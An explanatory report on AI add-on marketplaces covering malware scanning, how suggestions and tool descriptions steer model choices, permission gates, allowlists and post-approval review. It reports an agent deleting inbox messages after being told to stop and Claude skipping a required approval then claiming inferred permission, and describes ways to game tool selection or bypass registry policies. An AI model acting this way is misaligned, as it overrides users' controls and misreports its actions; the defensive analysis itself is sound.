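Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 skills and scans them with a tool that catches 87% of the malicious ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The number of correct flags depends on how many skills are malicious, which the marketplace doesn't know. The table shows the results for two possible shares.

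| | If 2% are malicious | If 12% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 200 | 1,200 |
| Malicious skills caught | 174 | 1,044 |
| Malicious skills missed | 26 | 156 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 196 | 176 |
| Total flags | 370 | 1,220 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 86% |

If 2% of skills are malicious, more than half the flags are wrong, even though the scanner clears 98% of harmless skills. There are 49 harmless skills for every malicious one, so wrongly flagging even 2% of them produces many false alarms. If 12% are malicious, about six in seven flags are correct, but the scanner misses six times as many malicious skills as it would at 2%.

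The calculation combines an 87% detection rate measured on real malicious skills with a 2% false-alarm rate measured on synthetic harmless ones, so the scanner might not achieve both in a real marketplace. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would flag 490 harmless skills in the case where 2% of skills are malicious, and only 26% of its flags would be correct. With ClawVet's false-alarm rate of 50.4%, it would flag more than 4,900 harmless skills.

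A flag should therefore send a skill to a reviewer, who can decide whether to block it. If the marketplace blocked every flagged skill automatically, it would reject 196 harmless skills in the 2% case, and their publishers would have to appeal. At half an hour per flag, reviewers would need 185 hours for 370 flags, which is manageable, but 610 hours for 1,220. SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes to scan each skill, or roughly 18 days for all 10,000 on one machine, but a marketplace can add machines more easily than it can hire reviewers.

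Reviewers can start with the skills that more than one detector flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a human check of skills on real marketplaces that either of two detectors had flagged. Only three of the 133 skills flagged by both were false alarms. One detector alone raised 20 of the 27 total false alarms, mostly on harmless skills about security.

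A reviewer who checks only flagged skills will never find the malicious ones that the scanner missed. In the 2% case, there are 26 of these among the 9,630 unflagged skills, so she would have to read about 370 chosen at random to find one. She would do better to choose the skills that could cause the most damage, such as those that can both use passwords and send data out. Pandey and colleagues found that this group was small enough to review by hand.

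None of these rates applies to the notes plugin. Its package contains little more than a server address, so a tool like SkillDetonate would have almost nothing to run. Reviewers would have to judge it by its tool definitions and by what the server does in the test account.

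## Ranking and suggesting add-ons

A listed add-on does nothing until it reaches a user's task. The notes plugin can reach one by four routes, and on most of them the user learns little about why it was chosen over other plugins.

| Route | Who decides | What the user can learn about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| She searches the catalogue | She does, from results that the operator puts in order | Her own search words explain why the plugin appeared, but not why it came first |
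| The catalogue features it | The operator | The heading above it, such as "Popular" or "New & Noteworthy" |
| The assistant suggests it in conversation | The operator's recommendation system | Whatever she can infer from the conversation |
| The model selects it from the add-ons she has installed | The model, from a list that the client supplies | That the tool ran, if the client shows this, but not why the model preferred it |

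According to OpenAI, users can find a newly published plugin in ChatGPT's directory by searching for its name or following a direct link, but it appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it. Someone who has never heard of the notes company is therefore unlikely to come across its plugin by browsing.

Some systems with many tools use a retrieval step to rank them and pick a shortlist before the model selects one. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested this kind of shortlisting on a collection of 370 tools. Their method put the right tool on the shortlist 90.3% of the time while showing seven tools on average, almost as good as always showing 50. Shorter lists also helped the model choose correctly. But the model can't choose a tool that misses the shortlist, and the user can't tell that it was ever a candidate.

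### The Peloton suggestions of December 2025

Within two months of launching ChatGPT apps, OpenAI drew criticism for suggesting them in conversations. In early December 2025, AI enthusiast Kol Tregaskes posted a screenshot of ChatGPT inviting him to "Find a fitness class" and connect Peloton, the exercise company, during an unrelated conversation. Yuchen Jin, co-founder of the AI startup Hyperbolic, had received the same suggestion in a conversation about Elon Musk and a podcast. Jin's repost drew almost 470,000 views, according to Jeffrey in *No, ChatGPT is not starting to show users ads, says OpenAI*.

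Much of the anger came from people on the Pro plan, who paid $200 a month and didn't expect advertising. Some Apple Music users also complained of repeated suggestions for Spotify. The test covered the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans outside the European Union, Switzerland and the UK. Users couldn't switch the suggestions off, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT e i suggerimenti fuori contesto*.

Dr. Web's *ChatGPT zeigt Werbung* reported that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan also saw promotions for the retailer Target in conversations about BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. The report names no affected user, so the evidence for the Target case is weaker than for the Peloton one.

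Three people at OpenAI responded on X:

- On 1 December, Daniel McAuley, the data lead for ChatGPT, wrote that the Peloton message was not an ad because there was "no financial component". He called it a suggestion to install Peloton's app, and admitted that its lack of relevance made for a bad and confusing experience.
- On 5 December, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that anything that feels like an ad needs careful handling and that "we fell short". OpenAI had turned off this kind of suggestion while it improved the model's precision. It was also looking at controls that would let users dial suggestions down or off.
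- On 6 December, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that there were no live tests of ads and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads".

Dr. Web put Turley's post before Chen's, but TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* reproduced both posts with their dates.

No evidence has emerged that Peloton paid. Developers found references to an "ads feature" in ChatGPT's Android app, which suggests that OpenAI was preparing for advertising but doesn't connect it to these suggestions. Users had to rely on posts by employees, because the suggestion appeared without an explanation or any disclosure of whether anyone had paid for it.

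### Suggestions, badges and paid ads since then

On 17 December, less than two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was experimenting with ways to bring up relevant apps in conversations, using three signals: the conversation's context, app usage patterns, and the user's preferences. It promised clear ways to give feedback. It hasn't explained how much each signal counts, or whether "usage patterns" means the user's own habits or everyone's.

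Suggestions are now a regular part of ChatGPT. On its current help page, OpenAI invites users to review a plugin suggested during a conversation but doesn't mention a setting to reduce or stop suggestions. Chen said the company was looking at such a setting.

OpenAI calls directory placement and proactive suggestions "enhanced distribution". A plugin may qualify if it shows strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction. Few plugins get enhanced distribution when they are first published, and developers can't request it. Enhanced distribution is separate from the "OpenAI Verified" badge and from the identity check that every publisher has to pass.

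| Status | How the notes plugin would get it | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| Published by a verified business | The company proves its identity | Who is responsible for the plugin |
| Listed in the directory | The plugin passes review and the company publishes it | The plugin met the minimum standard |
| Enhanced distribution | OpenAI selects the plugin | OpenAI thinks that people find it useful |
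| OpenAI Verified | OpenAI includes the company in a programme for selected developers | OpenAI reviewed it for quality, reliability and usefulness |

A missing badge isn't a bad sign, because OpenAI may simply not have included the developer in its programme.

On 16 January 2026, a few weeks after the Peloton episode, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for adult US users on the free plan. Subscribers to Go, which costs $8 a month, would also see ads, but Plus, Pro and business customers would not. Duffy (2026) reported in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT conversations* that the ads would appear below the answer, labelled "sponsored", and that OpenAI planned to keep them out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) still described ads as appearing on the free and low-cost plans in *Understanding the beginning of advertising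 on ChatGPT*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* that OpenAI was also testing more ad formats that month.

On paper, a suggestion for the notes plugin differs from an ad in its label, its position and how OpenAI selects it. OpenAI also bars plugins from serving their own ads. But a user on the free plan may see both kinds of message, and only the ad has a label that explains why it is there. OpenAI's rule that developers can't request enhanced distribution implies that they can't buy it, though the published rules don't say so. OpenAI planned to keep ads out of conversations about health, but the published rules don't do the same for suggestions.

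### How models choose between equivalent tools

When a user has installed two plugins that do the same job, the model has to pick one. Researchers have tested this choice by giving models tools that work equally well and changing only how the tools are presented.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), took 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each with one suitable tool. For each request, they made a copy of the tool with a sentence added to the end of its description, then offered the model both tools, in both orders. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 used each version correctly. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the model sometimes called both tools.

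| Claim in the added sentence | Edited tool | Original tool |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective function and "should be called whenever possible" | 78.3% | 10.5% |
| It is actively maintained | 79.7% | 18.6% |
| Google developed it | 66.7% | 46.5% |
| Over 100,000 users trust it | 57.9% | 45.0% |

None of these sentences changed what the tool did. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, responded just as strongly to the first sentence, but the claims about Google and the number of users had no effect on it. Order also mattered, since GPT-4.1 used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6% when the two descriptions were identical.

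Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked at real services instead of edited copies. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once. The researchers then measured how far each service's share of the calls was from a fair share:

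bias = ½ × Σ |share of service *i* − 1/*K*|

*K* is the number of services, here five, so a fair share is one fifth. The score is 0 if all five get equal use and 0.8 if one gets every call. If one service got 60% of the calls and the others 10% each, the score would be 0.4. The researchers calculated a second score in the same way for positions in the list, and averaged the two. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. When a model did not clearly favour one service, the order of the list affected its choices more.

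The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. A model's familiarity with a service may account for some of the rest. When the researchers gave a small model extra training on text about one service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to about 12%. A company that appears all over the web might therefore have an advantage that no reviewer could find in its listing.

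These models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In August and September 2026, Li, Qiao and Gao tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026). They changed one part of a tool's definition at a time and used a statistical model to separate the effect of each change from that of position.

The input schema mattered most. In an email tool, renaming the field `to` as `recipient_id` cut the tool's share against an otherwise identical tool to between 1% and 10%. Renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The models may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an internal identifier instead of an email address, and the drop disappeared when both fields had the same description. Blankenstein and colleagues had found that parameters mattered least, but they scrambled only the field descriptions,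 not the names, so the two results can both be right.

List position still decided many choices between similar tools. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. But when a request asked for a copy to a second recipient and only one email tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

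Models can usually tell when a tool is plainly unsuitable but do worse when they have to compare numbers, according to *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), which tested two small OpenAI models. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of picks by about 43 percentage points. Praise never led either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, praise raised the smaller model's picks of it from 16% to 51%. In one case, the task involved a 300 MB file and the praised tool accepted only 5 MB. Wang describes the results as provisional until independent ratings of the phrases are complete, and the comparison of limits was not part of the original plan.

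In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Wang also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In the order-placing test by Li and colleagues, the same model nearly always chose the first. The preference changes with the setup, so a client can't correct for it by learning which slot a model prefers, and shuffling the list for each request is safer.

### When publishers compete on descriptions

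In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI agents write tool descriptions. They took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran each one in advance to find out which questions it could answer. Agents acting for the sellers then rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds, told only to get their tool selected more often. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, acted as buyers and saw only the descriptions.

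All five models that played the sellers ended up writing descriptions that claimed more than the tools delivered. With four of them, the buyers still did about as well as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied each other until the descriptions looked alike, and the buyers mostly took whichever tool came first. The buyers' success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to what random choice would give. Between a quarter and two fifths of their choices were tools that could answer almost nothing.

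Real buyers would also see names and schemas, so this market was easier to corrupt than most. But a bad choice is hard to recover from, because models tend to accept what a tool returns. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in the results of three tools and tested 14 models. On average, the models accepted 68% of the corrupted web search results.

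Several remedies have some evidence behind them. Wang found that listing limits in structured fields, with no sales text, raised the smaller model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Tang and colleagues propose that platforms publish records of what each tool returned beside its description. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model discard the services that couldn't do the job and then chose among the rest at random, which sharply reduced the bias. Random choice gives all publishers the same chance, including careless ones, so an operator who used it would have to filter by review status first.

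### Fair-play rules

Both large directories prohibit publishers from steering the model. OpenAI's fair-play rule bars publishers from using titles, descriptions, annotations or any other field the model can read to manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins, or to interfere with fair discovery. Related rules bar comparisons with other products, unverifiable claims, and tool names such as `pick_me`, `best` or `official`. Publishers also can't use a description to make the model use a tool more broadly than the user's request calls for.

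Under Anthropic's rule, an add-on must not coerce Claude into calling other software, or interfere with Claude's calls to it, unless the user asked for that. Its descriptions must not lead other add-ons to call it needlessly or conflict with other software in the directory.

If the notes company described `search_notes` as "the best way to search notes, to be used whenever possible", OpenAI's reviewers could reject it on two counts. They wouldn't object to "actively maintained" if it were true, although that claim worked about as well at getting GPT-4.1 to choose a tool. No rule stops the company from choosing field names that make models more likely to choose its tool, and no rule should, because clear field names help everyone.

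The rules also bind only publishers, but the client orders the tools before the model sees them, and that order can matter more than anything in the description. The false claims in the experiment by Tang and colleagues would break both directories' accuracy rules, but a reviewer could catch them only by running the tools.

### Why popularity is weak evidence of safety

A user who finds two similar add-ons will probably trust the one with more downloads or the higher rank. Popularity is some evidence that an add-on works, because if it crashed or returned nonsense, one of its many users would probably have complained.

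Users can judge whether `search_notes` finds the right note, but they can't see whether the company behind it also sends their searches to an advertiser. A plugin that did so could keep its high satisfaction scores for years, and OpenAI uses satisfaction to decide what to promote.

A high count may also reflect exposure more than merit. People install the add-ons that the catalogue displays prominently, and if the operator then promotes those add-ons further because of their installations, an early lead will grow by itself. When models choose the add-ons, the count also depends on which models are choosing. In two of the simulated Amazon markets, with the same tools and seller model, the most capable tool ended up with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's.

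Downloads also accumulate over an add-on's life, so most of them may predate the current version or even the current owner. An attacker who took over one of the abandoned repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues found would have inherited the skill's download count.

### What a suggestion record would contain

There is a good case for letting the assistant suggest add-ons unprompted. Most users don't know which add-ons exist, so they can't search for them by name. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to remind her what the plumber said, and mentions that she wrote it down in her notes app. She may not realise that ChatGPT could look it up with an add-on. Suggesting the add-on at that moment is more useful than featuring it on the marketplace's front page. It may also be safer, if she would otherwise search the web and install an unreviewed server.

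But she is likely to treat the suggestion as advice from the assistant, and she can't tell good advice from promotion without more information. A label is easy to add and also has some effect on models. In Wang's exploratory tests, marking a listing "Sponsored" cut its share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models.

An operator could go further and keep a record of each suggestion, whatever the law requires of recommender systems. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's directory rules provide for one. For the notes plugin it might look like this:

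```json
{
  "suggested": "Example Notes",
  "reason": {
    "summary": "You mentioned your notes app",
    "signals": ["conversation"]
  },
  "payment": {
    "paid_placement": false,
    "other_commercial_interest": "none"
  },
  "review": {
    "status": "listed",
    "openai_verified": false,
    "definitions_last_checked": "2026-11-02"
  },
  "alternatives": [
    { "name": "Other Notes", "position": 2, "not_chosen": "weaker match" }
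  ]
}
```

The recommendation system should log the signals behind each suggestion. Asking the model to explain the suggestion afterwards would be less reliable, because if the model favoured an add-on for being first on a list, its explanation may omit that.

The **payment** entry needs to cover more than payment for placement, because a partnership or a share of later sales can give the operator an interest in the suggestion even if nobody paid for it. This entry would have immediately answered the main question about Peloton.

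In the review status, a date shows users how long ago the last check was, and separate entries for the listing and the badge keep users from confusing the two.

**Alternatives considered.** An auditor can tell whether an operator favours its partners from thousands of records, but not from one. If the records include the shortlists and positions, the auditor could apply the measure from *BiasBusters* to real suggestions and see which publishers get more than their share of them.

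The user needs to see only the first two entries, with the rest one click away. The full record would reveal something about her conversation, so it should stay in her account, and auditors should get only a copy with the personal details removed.

Operators can reasonably keep the exact weights of their ranking signals private, since publishing them could help publishers game the rankings. That risk doesn't justify withholding whether someone paid for a plugin's placement or when anyone last checked the plugin.

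## Installing add-ons and switching them on

Suppose the user accepts a suggestion and installs the notes plugin. It can't read her notes until she signs in to the notes service, and at work her employer may have blocked the plugin. *Activation* is the set of steps someone has to complete before an installed add-on can act. A person could stop the add-on at any of these steps, provided the product includes that step and shows enough information there.

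### Five gates

| Gate | Who decides | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator approval | The organisation, before anyone installs | The publisher, the tool definitions, the data the add-on can reach, and the date of the last review |
| Installation | The user, unless an administrator installs it for her | The parts of the package, and anything that will run on her own machine |
| Account connection | Whoever controls the account | Which account, how much access, what data goes to the publisher, and how to disconnect |
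| Enabling in a conversation | The user | Which add-ons the model can use right now |
| Confirmation of a call | The user, or a rule that someone set earlier | The effect in plain words, what it applies to, and whether she can undo it |

Few products have all five. Installation and account connection often run together, and many assistants have no gate for individual conversations.

Software outside the model has to enforce the final check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

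### ChatGPT and Codex

ChatGPT's directory separates public plugins, plugins from the user's workspace (her organisation's shared account), and personal plugins that she made or that someone shared with her. OpenAI's directory review covers the public plugins. A new workspace plugin starts private, and OpenAI tells its creator to review and test it before sharing it.

Before installing a plugin, the user can look at its description, skills, apps and setup requirements. OpenAI promised in December 2025 that when she connects an app, ChatGPT would also show which types of data it may share with the publisher and link to the privacy policy. Some apps use a connection that an administrator has already set up, so she never sees a sign-in screen for them. ChatGPT doesn't ask her to switch on an installed plugin in each conversation.

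Workspace administrators choose between two installation policies. "Available" lets members install the plugin themselves, while "Installed" installs it for everyone eligible, so members no longer decide whether to install it. In Enterprise workspaces, members can use plugins by default, but they can't upload plugins or create ones with MCP servers until an administrator allows it.

In July 2026, OpenAI kept plugins and their apps off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Within months, it changed the default for new workspaces on those plans, which now start with a selected set of apps switched on. Business workspaces have apps on by default. Existing workspaces keep their old settings, so administrators have to check their own consoles, because two companies on the same plan can have different settings.

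She also has to check it in two places, because OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes plugin installation and app access as separate controls. If she disables the notes app, any skills in the plugin that don't need the app may keep working.

Codex has similar policies. According to *Codex CLI Plugin System*, an independent guide to the version released in March 2026, a code repository can carry its own list of plugins. If the list marks a plugin `INSTALLED_BY_DEFAULT`, Codex installs it on opening the repository, so the repository's author decides for everyone who opens it. A user can set `enabled = false` to keep an installed plugin out of her sessions. If she uninstalls it, its app connections stay in ChatGPT until she removes them separately.

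The best outside evidence on confirmation of individual tool calls is *How Agents Ask for Permission*, for which Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

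### Claude and GitHub Copilot

Anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any MCP server unless an administrator has set up restrictions. Anthropic reviews the servers in its directory but doesn't security-audit them.

If an administrator deploys a `managed-mcp.json` file, Claude Code loads only the servers in that file and any others the administrator provides or allows. The administrator can also let users add their own servers, subject to an *allowlist* (servers that may run) and a *denylist* (servers that may not). A server that matches both lists is blocked. Users can widen the allowlist unless the administrator sets `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, because Claude Code otherwise merges it with the allowlist in each user's own settings. A blocked server can disappear without any message, and Anthropic advises administrators to warn users beforehand.

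The Claude chatbot offers three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner found that Claude didn't always ask when the setting was "Needs approval". It created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. Both products may have changed since.

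Claude Code also no longer requires user confirmation by default on most individual and small-team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it flags as risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Specific permission rules still apply before the classifier runs.

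GitHub Copilot has one policy that turns MCP servers on or off across its clients. GitHub recommends leaving it on and, if necessary, restricting people to an approved list. The list goes in a settings file that users can't override. GitHub made this control generally available in August 2026 (*MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026). If the configuration is malformed, Copilot blocks the server. The control covers the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and Visual Studio Code, so a company whose developers use other editors needs another control for those editors.

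### Private registries and allowlists

A private registry is a catalogue that an organisation runs for its own staff. It can combine selected entries from the public MCP Registry with servers that exist only inside the company. According to GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), a private registry helps developers find approved servers and, combined with a "Registry only" policy, stops them from running any others.

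GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that the registry policy compares only server names or IDs, and that people can bypass it by editing configuration files. The feature is still in preview, and GitHub recommends the managed settings file instead. Anthropic similarly warns that a user can label any server `github`.

An allowlist entry that matches an address or a command is harder to evade. It can also be broad or narrow. These examples use the forms that Claude Code and Copilot accept:

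| Allow by | Example entry | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | `https://mcp.example.com/*` | Every server at that address, including ones the company adds later |
| Add-on | `https://mcp.example.com/notes` | The notes server, whatever code it runs that day |
| Version | `["npx", "-y", "@example/notes-server@1.0.0"]` | One numbered release of the local package |

Allowing add-ons by publisher takes the least work and suits a supplier the organisation has already vetted. But if the address belongs to a hosting company, the pattern could let in every customer who hosts a server there.

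For most remote servers, the narrowest approval an organisation can give is for an individual add-on, because the organisation can't pin code that runs on someone else's machine.

Allowing by version gives the most control over local code, but someone has to approve each update, including security fixes. If the administrator leaves `@1.0.0` out of the command, the package store determines the version. Claude Code also ignores environment variables (settings a program reads at startup) when it compares commands, and Anthropic notes that some of them change what a program loads. The administrator can lock those values by defining the server in `managed-mcp.json`.

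Plugins need a separate list, since they can contain skills that never connect to a server. In Claude Code, `strictKnownMarketplaces` limits where plugins can come from. According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, the restriction applies to adding a marketplace and to installing and updating plugins. Atlan, a data company with its own Claude Code plugin, provides a template that also ties the marketplace to one tagged release. The customer replaces that tag with the one for the release it has approved. The tag has to appear in two settings, and Atlan warns that setting it in only one is a misconfiguration and doesn't give a partial pin.

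### Do people read permission prompts?

Long before AI agents, research on phones and browsers found that Android users paid little attention to permissions and understood them poorly, and that people stopped noticing security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises these studies.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about coding agents. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so it is probably more common than reported.

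Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which proves little on its own because most of the requests are probably harmless. In a more informative test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session Anthropic's researchers replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

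Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Real users might be more careful, but it is hard to believe that this would close a gap of 75 percentage points.

People do better in some conditions. Yan gave 113 adults from outside the software industry a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over one day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. They also distinguished between the unrequested actions, with 88% approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approving a public post saying that the user was travelling.

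A terminal command is much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt didn't show the user what would happen. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval.

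Setting rules in advance didn't help Yan's participants. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions. The experiment can't show why, and Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that an "ask" rule protects users by itself.

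Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan may need changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, people seem to engage more with an occasional question about the whole task than with frequent questions about its parts. A product should reserve confirmation for actions that do lasting damage, and use allowlists, scopes and sandboxes for the rest.

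### When an agent installs the add-on

An agent that lacks a tool can look for one, install it and use it within the same task, so the user may not get a chance to approve the installation. ChatGPT's Plugin Creator already works somewhat like this. It builds a plugin during a conversation, and OpenAI says that plugins running on the user's own computer install automatically and may not show an installation card.

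Other gates can vanish along with it:

- **Account connection** disappears if the agent can use a password or access key stored on the machine, or a browser where the user has already signed in.
- **Enabling in a conversation** disappears if the client loads new add-ons immediately. In the March version of Codex, plugin changes took effect only in the next session, which at least gave the user time to notice. Helper agents inherited the main session's plugins, so one installation could reach several agents.
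- **Confirmation of a call** may pass to a classifier such as Claude's auto mode, or disappear if the user has turned approvals off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Administrator approval is the easiest check to keep. Claude Code checks a server against the administrator's lists before loading it, whether a user or a plugin added it. However, an agent that runs with the user's privileges can probably change the user's personal settings, and in Claude Code those settings can widen the company's allowlist unless the administrator has locked it. The same agent could edit the configuration files that GitHub's "Registry only" policy relies on. The lists therefore need to be in a managed file that only an administrator can edit, and the agent shouldn't have administrator rights. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues,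 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant those rights.

An allowlist for MCP servers also does not stop an agent from downloading a program and running it from the command line, because the program never registers as a server. Preventing that requires a sandbox with restricted network access.

The account gate stays in place if the notes service requires a person to sign in again. A client can keep the installation gate by treating the agent's choice as a request. The client would show the user the add-on's name, its publisher, the catalogue it came from and the task that prompted the search, then wait for approval. This would interrupt some long jobs, so an organisation could let agents install add-ons without asking from a short list it has already approved.

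### A rule for the notes plugin

Suppose a company wants its office staff to use the notes plugin. It is happy for the assistant to read notes after one approval, but wants a person to confirm every deletion. The plugin has no deletion tool yet, so the company writes the rule before one arrives:

```json
{
  "plugin": "Example Notes",
  "server": "https://mcp.example.com/notes",
  "roles": ["office-staff"],
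  "installation": "available",
  "agent_may_install": false,
  "account": "each user's own",
  "tools": {
    "search_notes": "approve_once",
    "read_note": "approve_once",
    "delete_note": "confirm_each_call",
    "*": "block"
  },
  "approve_once_expires_after_days": 90
}
```

This format is invented, and in a real product the company would have to spread the rule over several settings. The administrator sets everything in the file. Each employee decides whether to install the plugin and connect her account, and her first approval covers both reading tools for 90 days. The last line under `tools` blocks anything the rule doesn't name.

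It makes sense to show fewer prompts for read-only access. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. The employee's sign-in should therefore start with a read-only scope, although in this case that still exposes private notes.

The deletion prompt should give the note's title, the request that led to the deletion, and whether she can restore the note:

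> Delete "Boiler repair, March"? You asked: "Clear out my old notes." You can restore it from the trash for 30 days.

The deletion prompt should have no "don't ask again" button, and the client should keep asking even if the user has approved the last ten deletions. If she wants to delete 50 notes, she should do it in the notes app, because she is unlikely to still be reading the prompts by the fiftieth.

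She may still approve the wrong deletion. In Yan's experiment, 35% of the participants who reviewed every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that they hadn't asked it to delete. A trash folder would let her recover the note, but the notes service has to provide one.

Before rolling out the plugin, the administrator should test the rule in each client the staff use. Once `delete_note` exists, she can create a test note, ask the assistant to delete it, and check whether the prompt appears.

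## Handling changes after approval

OpenAI's approval of the notes plugin covers one package and one set of tool definitions. Within a year of approval, the notes company may have rewritten most of the server and added several tools. A new user will see the same name and much the same listing, but may be using something quite different from what the reviewers tested.

This can happen even when the company is honest. Software needs fixes, so a catalogue's operators can't forbid all changes. They have to decide which changes to check, and they can check only those they can detect.

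### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example for the notes plugin | Can the catalogue see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The listing | A new description or icon | Yes, because the operator publishes the listing |
| Tool definitions | A new `folder` field in `search_notes` | Yes, if it asks the server for its tool list again |
| Bundled skill files | A new step in a SKILL.md file | Yes, if it stores the files. If it only links to a repository, it has to download them again and compare |
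| Server code | `search_notes` starts copying searches to an advertiser | No. It can only call the tool and look for different results |
| Content fetched from elsewhere | A web page that a skill tells the agent to read | Only by fetching the page, which may change again an hour later |

Even changes to what a listing contains can be missed, because a company can rewrite its privacy policy without changing the link. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022), a paper on voice assistants, suggests that platforms check these links regularly or host the policies themselves.

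### OpenAI's continuous review

As of November 2026, OpenAI handles changes to tool definitions through what it calls continuous review. After a plugin is first published, OpenAI regularly fetches the server's tool list (daily, according to its submission guide) and compares it with the published definitions, including the descriptions, schemas and annotations. Publishers can also request an immediate scan after deploying a change.

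The result depends on the type of change:

- **Deleted tools** leave the published list as soon as a scan detects the deletion, without waiting for any checks.
- **New tools** stay unavailable until they pass automated checks.
- **Changed tools** keep their old definition until the new one passes. Meanwhile, the publisher can compare the "Held update" with the "Live definition" in OpenAI's dashboard.

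Each tool passes or fails separately. In OpenAI's example, a publisher adds `create_note`, changes `search` to accept a `folder`, and deletes `archive_note`. Suppose the publisher deploys all three changes at noon on Monday, and the next scan runs on Tuesday morning. `create_note` passes the checks, but OpenAI holds the update to `search`.

| Tool | Monday afternoon | After Tuesday's scan |
|---|---|---|
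| `create_note` | Exists on the server, but users can't use it | Available |
| `search` | New code behind the old definition | Still new code behind the old definition, without `folder` |
| `archive_note` | Still on the published list, but calls to it fail | Gone from the list |

The live definition doesn't include `folder` yet, so the model keeps sending searches without one. If the publisher had made the new field required on the server, every search would fail until the update passed review. OpenAI therefore tells publishers to keep their servers compatible with the live definition. If a deployment breaks the plugin, the publisher should undo it instead of waiting for the review.

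A check that doesn't finish never counts as a pass, even if it found nothing wrong. Publishers who think a finding is mistaken can appeal to OpenAI's review team, which considers all the held tool changes from that scan together. Automatic updates stop during the appeal, so a publisher whose tool does have an error can usually update it faster by fixing the error and requesting another scan.

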